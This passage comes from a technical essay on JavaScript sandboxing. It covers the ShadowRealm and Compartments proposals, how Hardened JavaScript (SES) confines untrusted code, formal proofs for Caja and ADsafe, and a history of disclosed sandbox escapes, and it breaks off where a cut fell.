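TC39 moves proposals through numbered stages. *Documenting whether a proposal is ready to ship* (Ehrenberg, 2023) describes Stage 1 as an idea under discussion and Stage 2 as a feature that the committee wants and that has a first draft. Stage 3 is close to a final draft, and Stage 4 requires tests and at least two implementations. TC39 has since added Stage 2.7 for designs that it has approved in principle but still has to test.

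A realm is a JavaScript global environment with its own copies of the built-in objects. A page can get a second realm by creating an iframe, but that also creates a whole document. The Realms proposal would have let a program create a realm without the document. Patiño and Paradis report in *ShadowRealm* that the proposal reached Stage 1 in January 2017 and Stage 2 in May 2018. The original version let objects pass freely between realms. By May 2021, the proposal's champions had a version that let no objects across, according to *TC39 meeting, May 25-26 2021* (2021), a report from the team behind SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. This version suited browsers better but was less convenient for programmers. It reached Stage 3 that July under the name ShadowRealm.

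Functions and plain values can still cross, and the engine wraps each function:

```js
const room = new ShadowRealm();
const start = room.evaluate(gateSource);   // the guest's text, ending in a function
start(visitors.up);    // allowed
start(visitors);       // error: an object cannot cross
```

The museum can therefore hand over `up` itself, which it could not do by sending text messages to an iframe.

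The language part was fairly easy to build, and Firefox had it in August 2022, switched off by default. It was harder to decide which of the browser's own interfaces, such as the one for handling web addresses, should exist inside a ShadowRealm. In September 2023, Minor told TC39 on Mozilla's behalf, in *ShadowRealm*, that nobody could implement the proposal without a review of those interfaces and enough tests for them. Much of the browser's code relied on every global object belonging to a page or a background worker. The committee moved the proposal back to Stage 2.

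The champions wrote more tests. Igalia, a software consultancy that Salesforce was paying to work on the feature, looked for a rule to decide what to include. Its first attempt relied on a notion of "confidentiality", but Chimento (2024) told the committee in *ShadowRealm FYI Update* that reviewers of the HTML standard found this notion confusing.

The dispute is clearest in *ShadowRealm API*, a thread that Ms2ger (2024) opened to ask for Mozilla's position. Matthew Gaudet, who had built the feature in Firefox, praised the champions for responding to criticism but recommended a neutral position. For as long as the web lasted, designers of every new web interface would have to decide correctly whether it belonged in a ShadowRealm, and he thought that too great a burden for a feature with few users and existing workarounds. Caridy Patiño, a champion from Salesforce, replied that the original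 proposal had included only the language's own built-ins, and that browser makers, including Mozilla, had asked for the web interfaces they now found burdensome. "It sounds like we are going in circles," he wrote. Domenic Denicola answered that a browser maker could oppose the version without web interfaces and be neutral on the version with them without contradicting itself.

Patiño's point about who had added to the work was fair, but it did not reduce the work. WebKit's engineers, who build the engine of Apple's Safari, were also wary. In *Enable ShadowRealm*, Ms2ger (2024) asked them to turn the feature on. One engineer cited "the previous turmoil" and wanted to hear from other browsers first.

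Chrome's developers announced a prototype of ShadowRealm in December 2024. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2024) describes it as a way to run trusted code and warns that it is not a general security sandbox. Host and guest code share one process, with no separate memory to protect either. A team with Salesforce's needs might still want ShadowRealm for code it mostly trusts, but a portal with a hostile widget would need additional protection.

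By February 2025 the ShadowRealm proposal was at Stage 2.7. Igalia's *Summary of the February 2025 TC39 plenary* (2025) described the language questions as settled but browser makers' interest in the web part as still uncertain. TC39's *ECMAScript proposals*, which has entries up to May 2026, still lists the proposal at Stage 2.7. It links to notes from 28 meetings about the proposal, none later than February 2025. TC39's calendar lists three more meetings after May, the last scheduled for 30 November to 3 December 2026. Marquis (2026) still called it a proposal in a November conference talk, *Banishing JavaScript to the ShadowRealm*.

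### Frozen Realms and Compartments

A ShadowRealm gives each guest its own built-ins, which the guest can change. Frozen Realms, the proposal that continued SES within TC39, would instead have frozen one set for all guests to share. An old copy of TC39's proposal list, *ECMAScript*, shows it at Stage 1, with Miller, Chip Morningstar and Patiño as champions, and it is not among the current proposals at Stage 2 or above. The proposal fit poorly with TC39's 2012 agreement to aim for a single JavaScript without modes or dialects.

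The Compartments proposal would give each guest its own global object and its own modules, while all guests shared the frozen built-ins. `import` fetches code by name, so a guest that can import any module it can name has ambient authority. The host therefore has to decide which module each name loads. Farias, in *Compartments*, says the proposal reached Stage 1 in April 2020 and lists champions from Agoric, Salesforce and Moddable, which makes JavaScript software for small devices. The proposal's repository shows no changes after December 2022.

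Related work on modules has gone further, partly because it has other uses. For instance, ESM Phase Imports would let a program obtain a module's source as an object before running it. A host needs this to control what the module imports.

| Proposal | What it would add | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowRealm | A new realm that only functions and plain values can enter or leave | 2.7 |
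| Frozen Realms (SES) | Frozen built-ins that guests share | 1 |
| Compartments | A separate global object and modules for each guest | 1 |
| Source Phase Imports | Importing a module's source without running it, first for WebAssembly | 3 |
| ESM Phase Imports | The same for JavaScript modules | 2.7 |
| Module Expressions | Modules written inside other code | 2 |
| Module Declarations | Named modules within one file | 2 |
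| Mass Proxy Revocation | Cutting off many proxies at once | 1 |

Miller has had more success with proposals to repair freezing. He champions a Stage 3 proposal to stop classes from adding private fields to frozen objects, and a Stage 2.7 proposal for blocks of binary data that no code can change. Both would strengthen SES. Meanwhile, its developers distribute SES as a library that any JavaScript program can load.

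## How does Hardened JavaScript confine a program?

Hardened JavaScript, the current name for SES, adds three operations to the language. `lockdown()` repairs JavaScript's built-in objects and freezes them. `harden()` freezes one object and everything reachable from it. A `Compartment` runs code with its own global object, which holds the standard built-ins and any endowments the host chooses.

A host usually calls `lockdown` once, hardens the objects it wants to share, and gives them to a new compartment. The host and guest run in the same realm, so they can pass each other real objects and call each other's functions directly, which a ShadowRealm does not allow.

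### What lockdown has to repair

A host cannot withhold `Array.prototype` from a guest, so `lockdown` freezes it and the other intrinsics, which are the built-ins that all code in a realm shares.

Compartments can safely share a frozen `Array.prototype` because it never changes, so a guest that inspects it learns nothing about what other guests have done. Sharing also lets the test `list instanceof Array` work for arrays passed between compartments. The same test fails for an array from another iframe because each iframe has its own `Array`.

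Freezing only protects properties, however, and a frozen function may still depend on hidden state. `Math.random` typically computes each number from a stored value that every call advances. If two guests draw from the same generator, one can detect that the other has drawn a number, and the two can use this to signal. The library's documentation, reproduced on Socket's *ses* page, treats a shared generator as equivalent to shared memory that both guests can read and write. SES therefore has to deal with every built-in that hides state or reveals something about its surroundings:

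| Built-in | What a guest could do with it | What SES does |
|---|---|---|
| `Math.random()` | Detect that other code has drawn numbers | Disables it in compartments |
| `Date.now()`, `new Date()` | Read the clock and time other code | Disables them in compartments |
| `RegExp.lastMatch` and its relatives | Read text that other code has just matched | Removes them |
| `RegExp.prototype.compile` | Change a frozen regular expression | Removes it |
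| `toLocaleString`, `localeCompare` and others | Learn the computer's regional settings | Substitutes versions that ignore the region |
| `error.stack` | See which functions called it, and from which files | Hides it if the engine permits |
| `Function.prototype.constructor` | Run text as code in the real global scope | Substitutes a function that only throws an error |

Agoric's guide to lockdown's options explains how the `compile` method can do harm. JavaScript guarantees certain things about frozen objects, and a proxy keeps those guarantees only if the object behind it does. A guest could build a proxy around a regular expression that breaks the guarantees, then use the proxy to deceive code that relies on them.

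Error stacks are harder to give up, because programmers need them to find bugs. SES keeps each stack in a private table and replaces the host's `console` with one that can read the table. The programmer still sees the stack in the log, but a guest that catches the error does not. This works on V8, the engine in Chrome and Node.js, and on Firefox's SpiderMonkey. On Safari's JavaScriptCore, SES cannot hide the stack, so a guest may learn how files are arranged on the host's disk, but it gains no new powers because the stack is only text.

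The museum's entrance script could get `window` by running `up.constructor("return this")()`. The change in the last row of the table makes that expression throw an error after lockdown. Each compartment has its own working `Function`, which runs text with that compartment's globals.

Tessl's *Environment Hardening* describes lockdown as two steps, `repairIntrinsics` and `hardenIntrinsics`, which a host can also call separately. Between the two calls, the host can install shims, scripts that add features the engine lacks. A shim can alter the built-ins that every guest will use, so the host must review it carefully. The same is true of any script that runs in the realm before lockdown, and even of the tool that packages the application's files. SES's developers therefore recommend loading the library with its own script tag.

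Lockdown leaves all of the host's powerful objects, such as `fetch` and `document`, in the original global scope, which the developers call the start compartment, so a guest must never run there.

### What harden leaves changeable

`Object.freeze` protects one object, whereas `harden` follows its properties and prototypes and freezes everything it finds:

```js
const prices = harden({ ticket: { adult: 12, child: 6 } });
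prices.ticket.adult = 0;   // error
```

`harden` does not follow the variables inside functions, so a hardened visitor counter can still update its count. The project's website, Hardened JavaScript, calls such an object tamper-proof but not immutable.

A `Map` or `Set` stores its entries separately from its properties, so it still accepts new entries after it is hardened. If a host gives the same hardened map to two guests, they can use it to pass messages to each other. If the guests only need to look things up, the host should give them a function that does the lookup instead of the map.

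### A compartment starts with almost nothing

A new compartment has the shared intrinsics and its own versions of the functions that run text as code. It cannot access the network, files, a clock or a web page. The documentation describes guests without endowments as "only useful as glorified calculators".

The compartment's global object starts out mutable, so a guest can create global variables, but these don't appear in any other compartment. To keep two guests in the same compartment apart, the host must harden the global object before running them.

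The host also controls which modules a guest can import. It gives the compartment either a list of modules or a function that receives each requested name and supplies the module. It can link a name to a module in another compartment, so that guests share one instance.

Every compartment has its own `Compartment` constructor, so a guest can host further guests. A guest can pass on only its own endowments, or weaker versions of them.

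### A plugin with a log and one file

The museum keeps its daily visitor totals in a text file, and a volunteer has written a plugin that summarises them. The plugin needs to read that file and print a line of text. The museum runs this program in Node.js:

```js
import 'ses';
import fs from 'node:fs';

lockdown();

const log = harden(text => {
  console.log(`[plugin] ${text}`);
});

const totals = harden({
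  read: () => fs.readFileSync('totals.txt', 'utf8')
});

const plugin = new Compartment({
  globals: { log, totals },
  __options__: true
});

plugin.evaluate(pluginSource);
```

The odd `__options__` setting is temporary. It marks the newer way of calling the constructor, since older versions of SES took the globals as their first argument. The volunteer's code, which the museum has loaded into `pluginSource`, is short:

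```js
const days = totals.read().trim().split('\n');
log(`${days.length} days recorded`);
```

The plugin can do the following:

- read the current contents of `totals.txt` as often as it likes
- print any text to the museum's console
- use the frozen built-ins, create its own objects and run more code in its own compartment

It cannot do any of these:

- change `totals.txt` or open another file
- use the network, the clock or the random-number generator
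- replace `totals.read` or an array method for anyone else
- reach the museum's global object through `log.constructor`

As with the weather widget's logging function, the plugin could still publish the totals if the museum posted its console output on a public page.

Now suppose that the museum's programmer writes the file view differently and forgets to harden it:

```js
const totals = {
  path: 'totals.txt',
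  read() { return fs.readFileSync(this.path, 'utf8'); }
};
```

The view still has only a `read` method, and an honest plugin works as before. A dishonest one can add two lines:

```js
totals.path = 'payroll.txt';
log(totals.read());
```

The plugin can now read every file that the museum's own program can read, because the museum gave it a function that opens whatever file `path` names and didn't prevent the plugin from changing `path`. The compartment hasn't failed, since the plugin used only what the museum gave it.

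Hardening `totals` makes the assignment fail, but the plugin has another way in:

```js
log(totals.read.call({ path: 'payroll.txt' }));
```

With `call`, the caller chooses what `this` refers to, so `read` takes the path from the plugin's object instead of the museum's. Caja guarded against this kind of attack by restricting functions that mention `this`. Hardened JavaScript allows them, which makes old code easier to run, but the host must avoid the mistake itself. The museum's original version is safe because it fixes the file name inside the function, where the plugin cannot change it.

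In the discussion *Where exactly does developer responsibility end?*, someone asked the developers of Endo, the toolkit that includes SES, whether every escape through an endowed object is the host programmer's fault, and the reply was "Summarily, yes."

The `log` function has a smaller weakness. The plugin can pass it an object with its own `toString` function, which the museum's code will run while it builds the line of text. This does little harm here, but in a function that updates several records, the guest's code could run when only some have changed, and call the host again. Checking that `text` is a string prevents this. Where a host has to call guest objects, the documentation recommends promises, so that the guest's code runs after the host's has finished.

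### Catching every name on an ordinary engine

Browsers and Node.js don't have compartments, so the SES library imitates them. The hard part is handling free variables such as `document`. Caja rewrote them before the code ran, whereas SES uses the `with` statement, which Caja had banned.

A `with` block makes the engine look for each name among one object's properties first, and SES surrounds the guest's code with several such blocks. This is a simplified version:

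```js
const makeEvaluator = Function(`
  with (this.terminator) {
    with (this.globals) {
      with (this.evalOnce) {
        return function () {
          'use strict';
          return eval(arguments[0]);
        };
      }
    }
  }
`);
```

When the guest uses a name, the engine checks the guest's own variables first, then each block from the innermost outwards. `globals` is the compartment's global object, which holds `log` and `totals` for the museum's plugin. `terminator` is a proxy whose `has` trap returns true for every name, so a search for `document` stops there and returns `undefined` instead of reaching the page. The real library has a fourth layer for extra names that are not properties of the global object, according to Socket's *Comparing version 0.16.0 to 0.17.0* (2022).

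SES uses `with` blocks, which strict mode forbids, but it also needs the guest to run in strict mode. It therefore puts the `with` blocks in non-strict code and makes only the innermost function strict.

That function must call the engine's real `eval`, because no substitute can run text inside the surrounding blocks. But the guest must not get the real `eval`, because if it called it under another name, JavaScript would run the text in the true global scope. `evalOnce` therefore holds a getter that deletes itself and then returns the real `eval`. The innermost function reads `eval` first, which removes the getter, so when the guest writes `eval`, the search continues to the compartment's safe version.

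Comments in the SES source code describe an attack on this handover. An attacker makes a long chain of nested calls before asking SES to evaluate something, so that the engine runs out of stack space partway through. The resulting error could interrupt SES after it has made the real `eval` available but before the innermost function has used it up. SES's cleanup code therefore deletes `eval`, using only simple assignments and deletions because a function call might itself run out of stack space. If `eval` was still there, SES treats this as an attack and refuses to run any more code with that evaluator.

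The imitation is not perfect. Ordinary JavaScript throws an error when a program uses a name that doesn't exist. Since SES 1.12.0, which closed a leak described in Miggo's *CVE-2025-32792*, a guest gets `undefined` instead, which can hide a spelling mistake. When a guest calls one of its own global functions, the function receives the compartment's global object as `this`, although in strict code it should receive `undefined`. Because `import(...)` is syntax rather than a variable, `with` cannot catch it, so SES rejects guest programs whose text appears to contain it.

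This method also fails on web pages whose security policy forbids `eval`. An alternative would be to list every name in the guest's source and declare each one as a local variable around it. That would need neither `with` nor a proxy, but like Caja's translator, it would require the source in advance.

### Compartments inside a lightbulb

Moddable built compartments into XS, its JavaScript engine for small devices. The engine itself resolves names in each compartment, so it doesn't need nested `with` blocks or a borrowed `eval`.

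Moddable's *XS* gives the example of a lightbulb that runs small programs written by its owner. The manufacturer's code includes a light driver, a Wi-Fi module and a module that stores passwords. The owner installs a program that blinks messages in Morse code. If the manufacturer gives the program's compartment every module, the program can read the passwords. If it gives the compartment only the Morse code module and the light driver, importing the password module fails as though it did not exist.

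Freezing took Moddable little extra work. XS already froze nearly all the built-in objects so that it could store them in a device's read-only memory, which is usually more plentiful than its working memory.

A new compartment took about 2 kilobytes of working memory in Moddable's early version. The usual alternative was a worker, a separate JavaScript environment with its own memory, and even a minimal one took 6 to 7 kilobytes. Calls between compartments were also ordinary function calls, while calls to a worker had to pack their arguments into messages. Saving a few kilobytes matters on a device with very little memory but is negligible in a desktop browser.

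### One thread and one heap

The museum's volunteer can freeze the museum's whole program with one line:

```js
for (;;) {}
```

All compartments in a realm share a single thread, so this infinite loop stops everything else from running. Removing the plugin's endowments does not prevent this. The museum also takes this risk when it calls a function the plugin supplied or reads a property with a getter, because either can run guest code that never returns.

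Compartments also share a heap, the memory where a program keeps its objects, and a guest can fill it. The program may then crash or carry on with damaged data. Suppose the museum moves a visitor between galleries by subtracting one from the first gallery's count and then adding one to the second's. If memory runs out between the two steps, the engine may throw an error, leaving the visitor out of both counts. The JavaScript standard doesn't require an engine to stop the whole program when this happens. A guest can try to cause a similar failure by using up the call stack.

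Code with an accurate clock can sometimes infer secrets from how long operations take, which is one reason SES removes the clocks. But a guest may be able to build its own. If the museum lets the plugin send requests to a server, the plugin can estimate time by comparing its own progress with the arrival of replies, and more replies make the estimate more accurate. A `SharedArrayBuffer`, a block of memory shared between threads, can serve as a very precise clock, so hosts should never give one to a guest.

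Separate workers or processes address much of this. A worker has its own thread and heap, so the host can keep running while a guest loops, and can shut the worker down if it doesn't respond in time. A process provides stronger isolation, because the operating system separates its memory from other programs' and can limit how much it uses. SES's developers advise running a guest that needs a precise timer in its own process and keeping confidential data out of that process. The host can also delay or limit the guest's messages so that their timing reveals less.

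In exchange, the host has to wait for replies and loses direct function calls and shared objects, which were the main reasons to use compartments. The two kinds of boundary work well together. The museum could run the volunteer's plugin in its own process to protect itself from endless loops, and use a compartment inside that process to limit the plugin to one file. Without the compartment, the plugin would have whatever files and network access its process had.

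### Will existing code run, and how fast?

According to Endo's introduction, most JavaScript libraries written for Node.js run without changes because few modify global variables or built-in objects. Shims are the exception, since they exist to modify built-ins. When other libraries fail, the cause is almost always the override mistake, and replacing the failing assignment usually fixes it. These accounts come from the developers rather than a survey of packages, but they describe a much smaller burden than Caja's, whose gadget authors had to work with a substitute for the whole web page.

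Agoric's guide describes three levels of protection against the override mistake. The stronger levels let more old code run, but they also clutter debugging output. For example, inspecting a simple object in the editor VS Code can show many lines of irrelevant inherited properties.

Phone apps also use part of the system. LavaMoat, a set of tools for protecting programs from their own dependencies, has a package that runs lockdown in apps built with React Native. The package supports the Hermes and JavaScriptCore engines, but its developers had not tested it on V8 or the newer Static Hermes.

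SES adds work when a program starts because lockdown has to visit and freeze every shared intrinsic. SES also needs a large parser to read the source of a guest's modules. To reduce startup work, its developers moved the parser into a separate package so that programs without such modules don't have to load it.

The `with` blocks slow the guest down as it runs. *Mir (2020)* tested a different system for restricting JavaScript libraries on 50 libraries. That system also used `with`, which caused most of its overhead because the statement intercepted many accesses that had nothing to do with security, and because engines do little to speed up a feature that the standard discourages. SES probably has the same problems when guests use global names, though the size of the slowdown may be quite different.

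SES reduces this cost by checking which global names can no longer change and declaring them as constants close to the guest's code, so the engine doesn't have to search the outer blocks for them. Hardening a compartment's global object before running the guest should therefore improve both speed and security.

`harden` can be slow too, since it may have to visit many objects. Agoric added an option, meant for the carefully reviewed core of its own platform, that makes `harden` do nothing. XS has a fast built-in `harden`, which V8 lacked when Agoric wrote its guide.

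### Endo's bundles, messages and names

The museum's plugin was a single piece of text. Most real plugins have several files and depend on packages by other people. Endo has a tool, `bundle-source`, that packs a program and its dependencies into one file, called a bundle. A host can then load the bundle much as the museum loaded its text. Following the pattern in Endo's *Hardened JavaScript Security*, the museum would write:

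```js
import { importBundle } from '@endo/import-bundle';

const plugin = await importBundle(bundle, {
  endowments: harden({ log, totals })
});
```

Endo can also give each package its own compartment. A package that formats dates then doesn't get network access just because another package in the same program needs it.

Another part of Endo lets programs use objects in other processes or on other machines. It provides a function called `E`, after the language:

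```js
const total = await E(visitors).up();
```

`E(visitors).up()` sends a request to the counter and immediately returns a promise for the answer. The same line works whether the counter is in the same program or on a computer in another country. This is close to what Miller wanted from the `!` operator, which JavaScript did not adopt.

The counter stays on the museum's computer. When the museum sends a reference to it, Endo gives the counter a number and records that number for this one connection. The program at the other end receives a stand-in object. When that program uses `E` to call a method on the stand-in, Endo sends back the number, the method's name and any arguments. A stranger who learns the number cannot use it over a different connection, and guessing other numbers on the same connection can only reach objects that the museum has already shared there. Endo turns messages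 into references automatically, but in 2007 the museum would have had to write that code itself to share `up` with an iframe.

A program can also send a message to a result that has not arrived yet:

```js
const total = await E(E(museum).getCounter()).read();
```

Endo can send both requests at once, and the museum's computer passes the counter from the first to the second. This saves a round trip over a slow connection.

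People also need a way to refer to these objects, and the numbers a connection assigns are no use to them. Endo includes a background program, the Pet Daemon, that stores a user's capabilities under names the user chooses, called pet names. One curator might save the visitor counter as `entrance` while another saves the same counter as `front-door`. A name has meaning only in its owner's list, so a guest that guesses `entrance` gets nothing unless somebody has put the counter in the guest's own list under that name.

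By default, the daemon gives each guest its own worker, which in early versions was a separate Node.js process. An endless loop in a guest's code blocks only that guest, and the user can shut it down. Those versions did not limit memory, so a guest that used too much could still slow the whole computer.

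## Have these sandboxes been proved safe, and how were they broken?

Researchers have proved that the core of Caja's language can keep programs apart, and have checked almost all of ADsafe's library by machine. But people kept finding ways out of Caja and SES, mostly through parts that no proof had covered, such as the code that reads a guest's source text and the tamed versions of browser functions.

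### Capability safety and authority safety

In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly reported that they knew of no proof for E or similar languages based on the exact rules by which programs run. The existing arguments used diagrams showing which objects hold references to which others.

They describe a running page as a heap H, the program's memory, and a program t that is about to run. An action is a read or a write of one property of one object, and a write can influence a later read of the same property. The authority of t, auth(H, t), is a set of actions that includes everything t might do to the objects already in H, and it may also include actions t would never perform.

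Suppose that t runs and changes the heap from H to K, and that another program, u, runs next. A language is authority safe if it satisfies two rules for all such programs:

- **Only connectivity begets connectivity.** If nothing t does can influence u's authority, that authority stays the same: auth(K, u) = auth(H, u).
- **No authority amplification.** If t can influence it, u gains at most t's authority and authority over newly created objects: auth(K, u) ⊆ auth(H, u) ∪ auth(H, t) ∪ N, where N is the set of actions on objects that exist in K but not in H.

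The first rule lets a host check its guests before any of them run. Taly's slides for the paper explain why this is otherwise difficult, using two guests, Alice and Bob. The host can compare their authorities in H, but Bob will run in K, which the host cannot inspect in advance. Under the rule, if their authorities don't overlap in H, Alice's program cannot change Bob's authority, so they still don't overlap when Bob's program runs.

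Capability safety is stricter than authority safety. In the model, each capability gives the right to read or write one property of one object, and its authority cannot exceed what a program could reach by starting from that capability and following references. A program's authority is the union of the authorities of all its capabilities. Capability safety requires the two rules to hold for each capability separately. They then hold for the union too, so every capability-safe language is authority safe. Miller's four ways of getting a reference also follow from the definition.

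A language appears able to be authority safe without being capability safe. Maffeis and colleagues built another subset of JavaScript, which allows `this`, `with` and global variables, and proved it authority safe. They could not find a useful fixed list of capabilities for it, because a program's abilities in that subset depend on what the global variables contain at the time. A host can therefore isolate its guests without object capabilities, although the capability model gives language designers a way to achieve isolation.

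The isolation theorem covers only guests that do not interact. It does not cover the museum's entrance and exit scripts, because one changes `count` and the other reads it. For guests that share objects, the model provides only the weaker limit in the second rule.

### Which part of Caja did they prove safe?

Cajita, the smaller language inside Caja, had no formal specification, so Maffeis and colleagues worked out its rules from the published code and simplified them. Their version keeps Cajita's restrictions on free variables, `this` and `with`, and lets a module read and write properties only through the functions `getPub` and `setPub`.

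They proved that this language is capability safe, provided the two functions behave correctly. `getPub` must never return `eval`, `Function` or certain built-in methods, such as `sort`, which could return the global object when a script called it in an unusual way. Otherwise, it must return either the property's real value or nothing. `setPub` must change the requested property and no other.

The proof did not show that Caja's actual functions met these conditions. It also left out Valija, a language much closer to ordinary JavaScript. Caja supported Valija for the sake of existing code by compiling it into Cajita, at what the paper calls a "hefty performance cost". The model also left out Caja's substitute for the page. The result therefore supports Cajita's design but does not show that the program Yahoo and Google ran was safe.

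Working out exact definitions also helped the researchers find flaws in Caja's rivals. In Facebook's FBJS, any application could reach the `toString` function that all objects inherit and leave a message on it for another application. A hostile application could use similar access to replace a method that Facebook's own library relied on, and so get `window`. ADsafe had three holes, which Crockford fixed promptly. One was a library function that returned the global object when a guest called it without arguments.

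### Checking ADsafe's actual code

In *ADsafety*, Politz and colleagues examined the library that sites actually used. Its 1,800 lines contained about 60 calls to the browser's document functions and about 40 checks on the type of value a guest had supplied. A missing check could let a guest escape, and reviewers can easily overlook the omission. Caja was larger still, and the outside team that reviewed it in 2008 called it "hard to review".

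The researchers used a type checker, a program that works out, without running the code, what kinds of value each expression can produce. They defined a type called Widget for everything a guest may hold: numbers, text, and objects and functions that lead only to more Widget values. Real page nodes and `window` are not Widgets. Every function that ADsafe offered to guests had to accept any Widget values and return only Widget values. If all the functions pass this check, no sequence of calls can give a guest a real node.

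The checker took 20 seconds, and in the end only 11 lines remained unverified. Crockford had stated four goals, and the results differed for each:

| Goal for guests | Result |
|---|---|
| They cannot load new code | Proved |
| They cannot get direct references to page nodes | Proved |
| They cannot change the page outside their own area | Not proved, because it also depended on checks of the guest's HTML |
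| They cannot communicate with each other | False |

The type checker exposed several bugs. JSLint, the program that approved or rejected ADsafe guests, banned property names with certain underscores but missed quoted ones. A guest could use such a name to forge one of ADsafe's wrappers and make the library return a real node. Crockford, who had offered a plate of shrimp to anyone whose malicious program passed JSLint, conceded that he owed one.

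In another bug, a guest supplied an object where ADsafe expected text. The object produced a harmless value when ADsafe checked it and a different one when the browser used it. Crockford changed 18 functions to check that they had received actual text. He also pointed out that guests could leave data on shared built-in functions, as in FBJS, and then withdrew the claim that guests could not communicate.

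Even the proved goals depend partly on testing. The proof uses the model of JavaScript from *The Essence of JavaScript* (Guha, Saftoiu and Krishnamurthi, 2015), which reduces the language, except for `eval`, to a core that fits on three pages, and compares its behaviour with that of real JavaScript using Mozilla's test suite. Politz and colleagues also relied on tests to show that every guest that JSLint accepts fits the Widget type. They assumed that the host page adds nothing to the built-in prototypes, although they acknowledged that pages often do. Applying their method to Caja would have required a stronger type system and a much larger model of the browser.

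### Trying every possible call

A guest can call a host's functions in any order and with any arguments. *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011), by Taly, Erlingsson, Miller and colleagues, presented ENCAP, a tool that analyzes all these possibilities at once.

They give the example of a host that wants guests to add entries to a log without reading it. The following version is slightly adapted:

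```js
const entries = [];
const log = {
  add:   text => { entries.push(text); },
  store: (position, text) => { entries[position] = text; }
};
```

Neither function returns `entries`, and `add` is safe on its own. But a guest can call `store` with `"push"` as the position and its own function as the text. This replaces the array's `push` method, so the next call to `add` runs the guest's function with `this` referring to the private array.

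ENCAP turns the host's code into simple facts, such as "`entries` may refer to the array created on line 1", and applies rules about how references spread until it finds no new facts. It assumes that the guest stores everything it can reach in everything else it can reach, and makes every possible call. If no guest variable can refer to a protected object even then, the host's code is safe within the model. The researchers proved that this reasoning is sound, but the tool can raise false alarms because it ignores the order of statements and treats all calls to a function as one.

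The method needed a more predictable language than ordinary JavaScript, so the researchers defined a simplified SES. It has no getters or setters, and every call to `eval` must list the outside variables that the new code may use.

ENCAP took about five and a half minutes to analyse ADsafe and found a leak that earlier reviewers had missed. One function let guests store a library under any name, including names ADsafe reserved for its own records. The researchers confirmed that a guest could use this to reach the document in Firefox, Chrome and Safari. After they added a check on the name, ENCAP found no route to the document. Politz and colleagues say their type checker catches this bug too.

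ENCAP also verified two small examples from the capability literature, one of them a mint that issues electronic money. For the mint, it proved that guests could not get the function that reduces a balance. That is necessary for keeping the total amount of money constant, but not sufficient. On Cajita's run-time library, ENCAP produced many false alarms because nearly every function there passed its result through `freeze`, and ENCAP mixed all those results together.

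### When the sandbox misreads the guest

A sandbox that inspects source text has to parse it exactly as the browser's engine does. JavaScript lets programmers write letters in a variable name as numeric codes. SES as used in Caja did not interpret these codes correctly, and it did not recognise a newer form introduced by ECMAScript 2015. A guest could therefore breach the sandbox completely by writing the name `window` in a form that SES did not detect, because the engine still supplied the real object. Caja's developers fixed the flaw and added a second barrier in case they later made similar mistakes with names.

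The flaw in how Caja renamed forbidden tags, disclosed in June 2019, involved HTML rather than JavaScript. Browsers treat the contents of certain tags as plain text, even if they look like markup. When Caja renamed one of these tags, the browser read its contents as markup, which Caja had never cleaned. Reid called this a complete breach of the document sandbox, although guest code without access to a document could not exploit it.

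New syntax could make SES unsafe even when SES handled the old syntax correctly. By late 2017 browsers had added the `import` expression and asynchronous functions, whose constructor can run text as code, much as `Function` does. *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14* (Reid, 2017) disclosed that SES did not account for either, so guests could run any code outside the sandbox. Caja's developers responded by always parsing and rewriting guest code to admit only syntax they understood. As a result, programmers lost accurate line numbers in error messages.

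The `import` expression caused another breach in 2023, in the newer SES with compartments. *Disclosure of Hardened JavaScript shim (ses) vulnerability CVE-2023-39532* (Kowal, 2023) credits Ricardo Vieitez Parra with discovering that SES's check for `import` missed the word when it came after the spread operator (`...`), which copies the contents of an object. The check presumably treated the word as an ordinary property name, which can also follow a dot.

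On Node.js, the guest could then run any code with the user's full authority. MITRE's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) notes that even a guest with no endowments could reach the host's `import`, and OSV's entry for the same flaw (2023) rates it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The developers warned the production users they knew of before publishing the details, and released a fix for every affected version series.

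### Four ways out in one month

In September 2019 two contributors reported four complete escapes from realms-shim, a library that SES then depended on. The library imitated the Realms proposal by taking a fresh set of built-ins from a hidden iframe or from Node.js. *Realms-shim Security Updates* (Warner, 2019) explains the causes in detail.

The first was the stack attack that comments in today's SES source still describe. If the stack ran out of space at the wrong moment, the library was left exposing the real `eval`, and the next guest code to look up `eval` received it.

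In the second escape, the guest submitted code that appeared to contain an HTML comment. The library rejected the code by throwing an error object from the host's realm, and the guest could follow that object's prototypes to the host's built-ins and alter them. The third escape reached the host's built-ins through an obscure feature for constructing objects.

The fourth exploited the code meant to fix the second. The library's function for catching host errors used the spread operator, which relies on a method of `Array.prototype`. A guest that replaced this method could intercept a host object as the function handled it. The attack did not work inside SES itself, because SES had frozen `Array.prototype`.

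The library had already had a security review in 2018. Warner pointed out that it was not yet widely used and that many applications did not run code from strangers. By then Caja's original SES and the newer one were separate programs, and according to a January 2019 message on Google Groups, neither Agoric nor Salesforce was likely to transfer fixes to the original.

A smaller leak, CVE-2025-32792, lasted until SES 1.12.0 closed it in 2025. Variables that a web page declares with `let` or `const` at the top level of a script are not properties of the page's global object. SES did not block those names, so guests could read the variables.

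### Mistakes in taming and freezing

Caja's tamed functions were another regular source of trouble. According to Caja's July 2009 advisory, a guest could forge one of the wrappers around page nodes and possibly trick Caja into giving it powerful objects. The developers' first repair failed, and Felix Lee of Yahoo found a full breach in Internet Explorer 6 and 7. In 2016 the problem was `google.load`, a function for loading Google's own libraries. *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31* (Reid, 2016) explained that Caja did not sanitize the function's arguments well enough, so guests could call functions on the host page, though without passing them arguments.

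Securitum, a security firm, chose to study Caja because any escape from its sandbox in Google's service would let an attacker run scripts on docs.google.com.

Freezing sometimes failed as well. Caja's advisory of February 2013 disclosed that the version running guests directly on the browser's engine had left some basic objects changeable. The older version, which rewrote guest code, did not have this flaw. In SES, `harden` missed some unusually named properties of typed arrays, which are blocks of numeric data. According to GitLab's *GMS-2022-5773* (2022), two guests sharing such an array could pass objects to each other through these properties. This was much less serious than an escape to the host, and hosts could avoid it by not sharing typed arrays.

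A browser bug could also break a sandbox. In February 2015 Mozilla (2015) announced that Firefox had let programs add properties to objects that Caja and SES had closed to additions. Both sandboxes depended on such objects staying closed, as the JavaScript standard requires.

In an April 2018 advisory, Caja's developers reported a flaw in an optional embedding feature of the old rewriting version, so the flaw presumably affected only some of the hosts that still used that version.

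### Which breaches could a proof have prevented?

None of these breaches contradicts the theorem about core Cajita. Each concerned something that the theorem assumed or left out:

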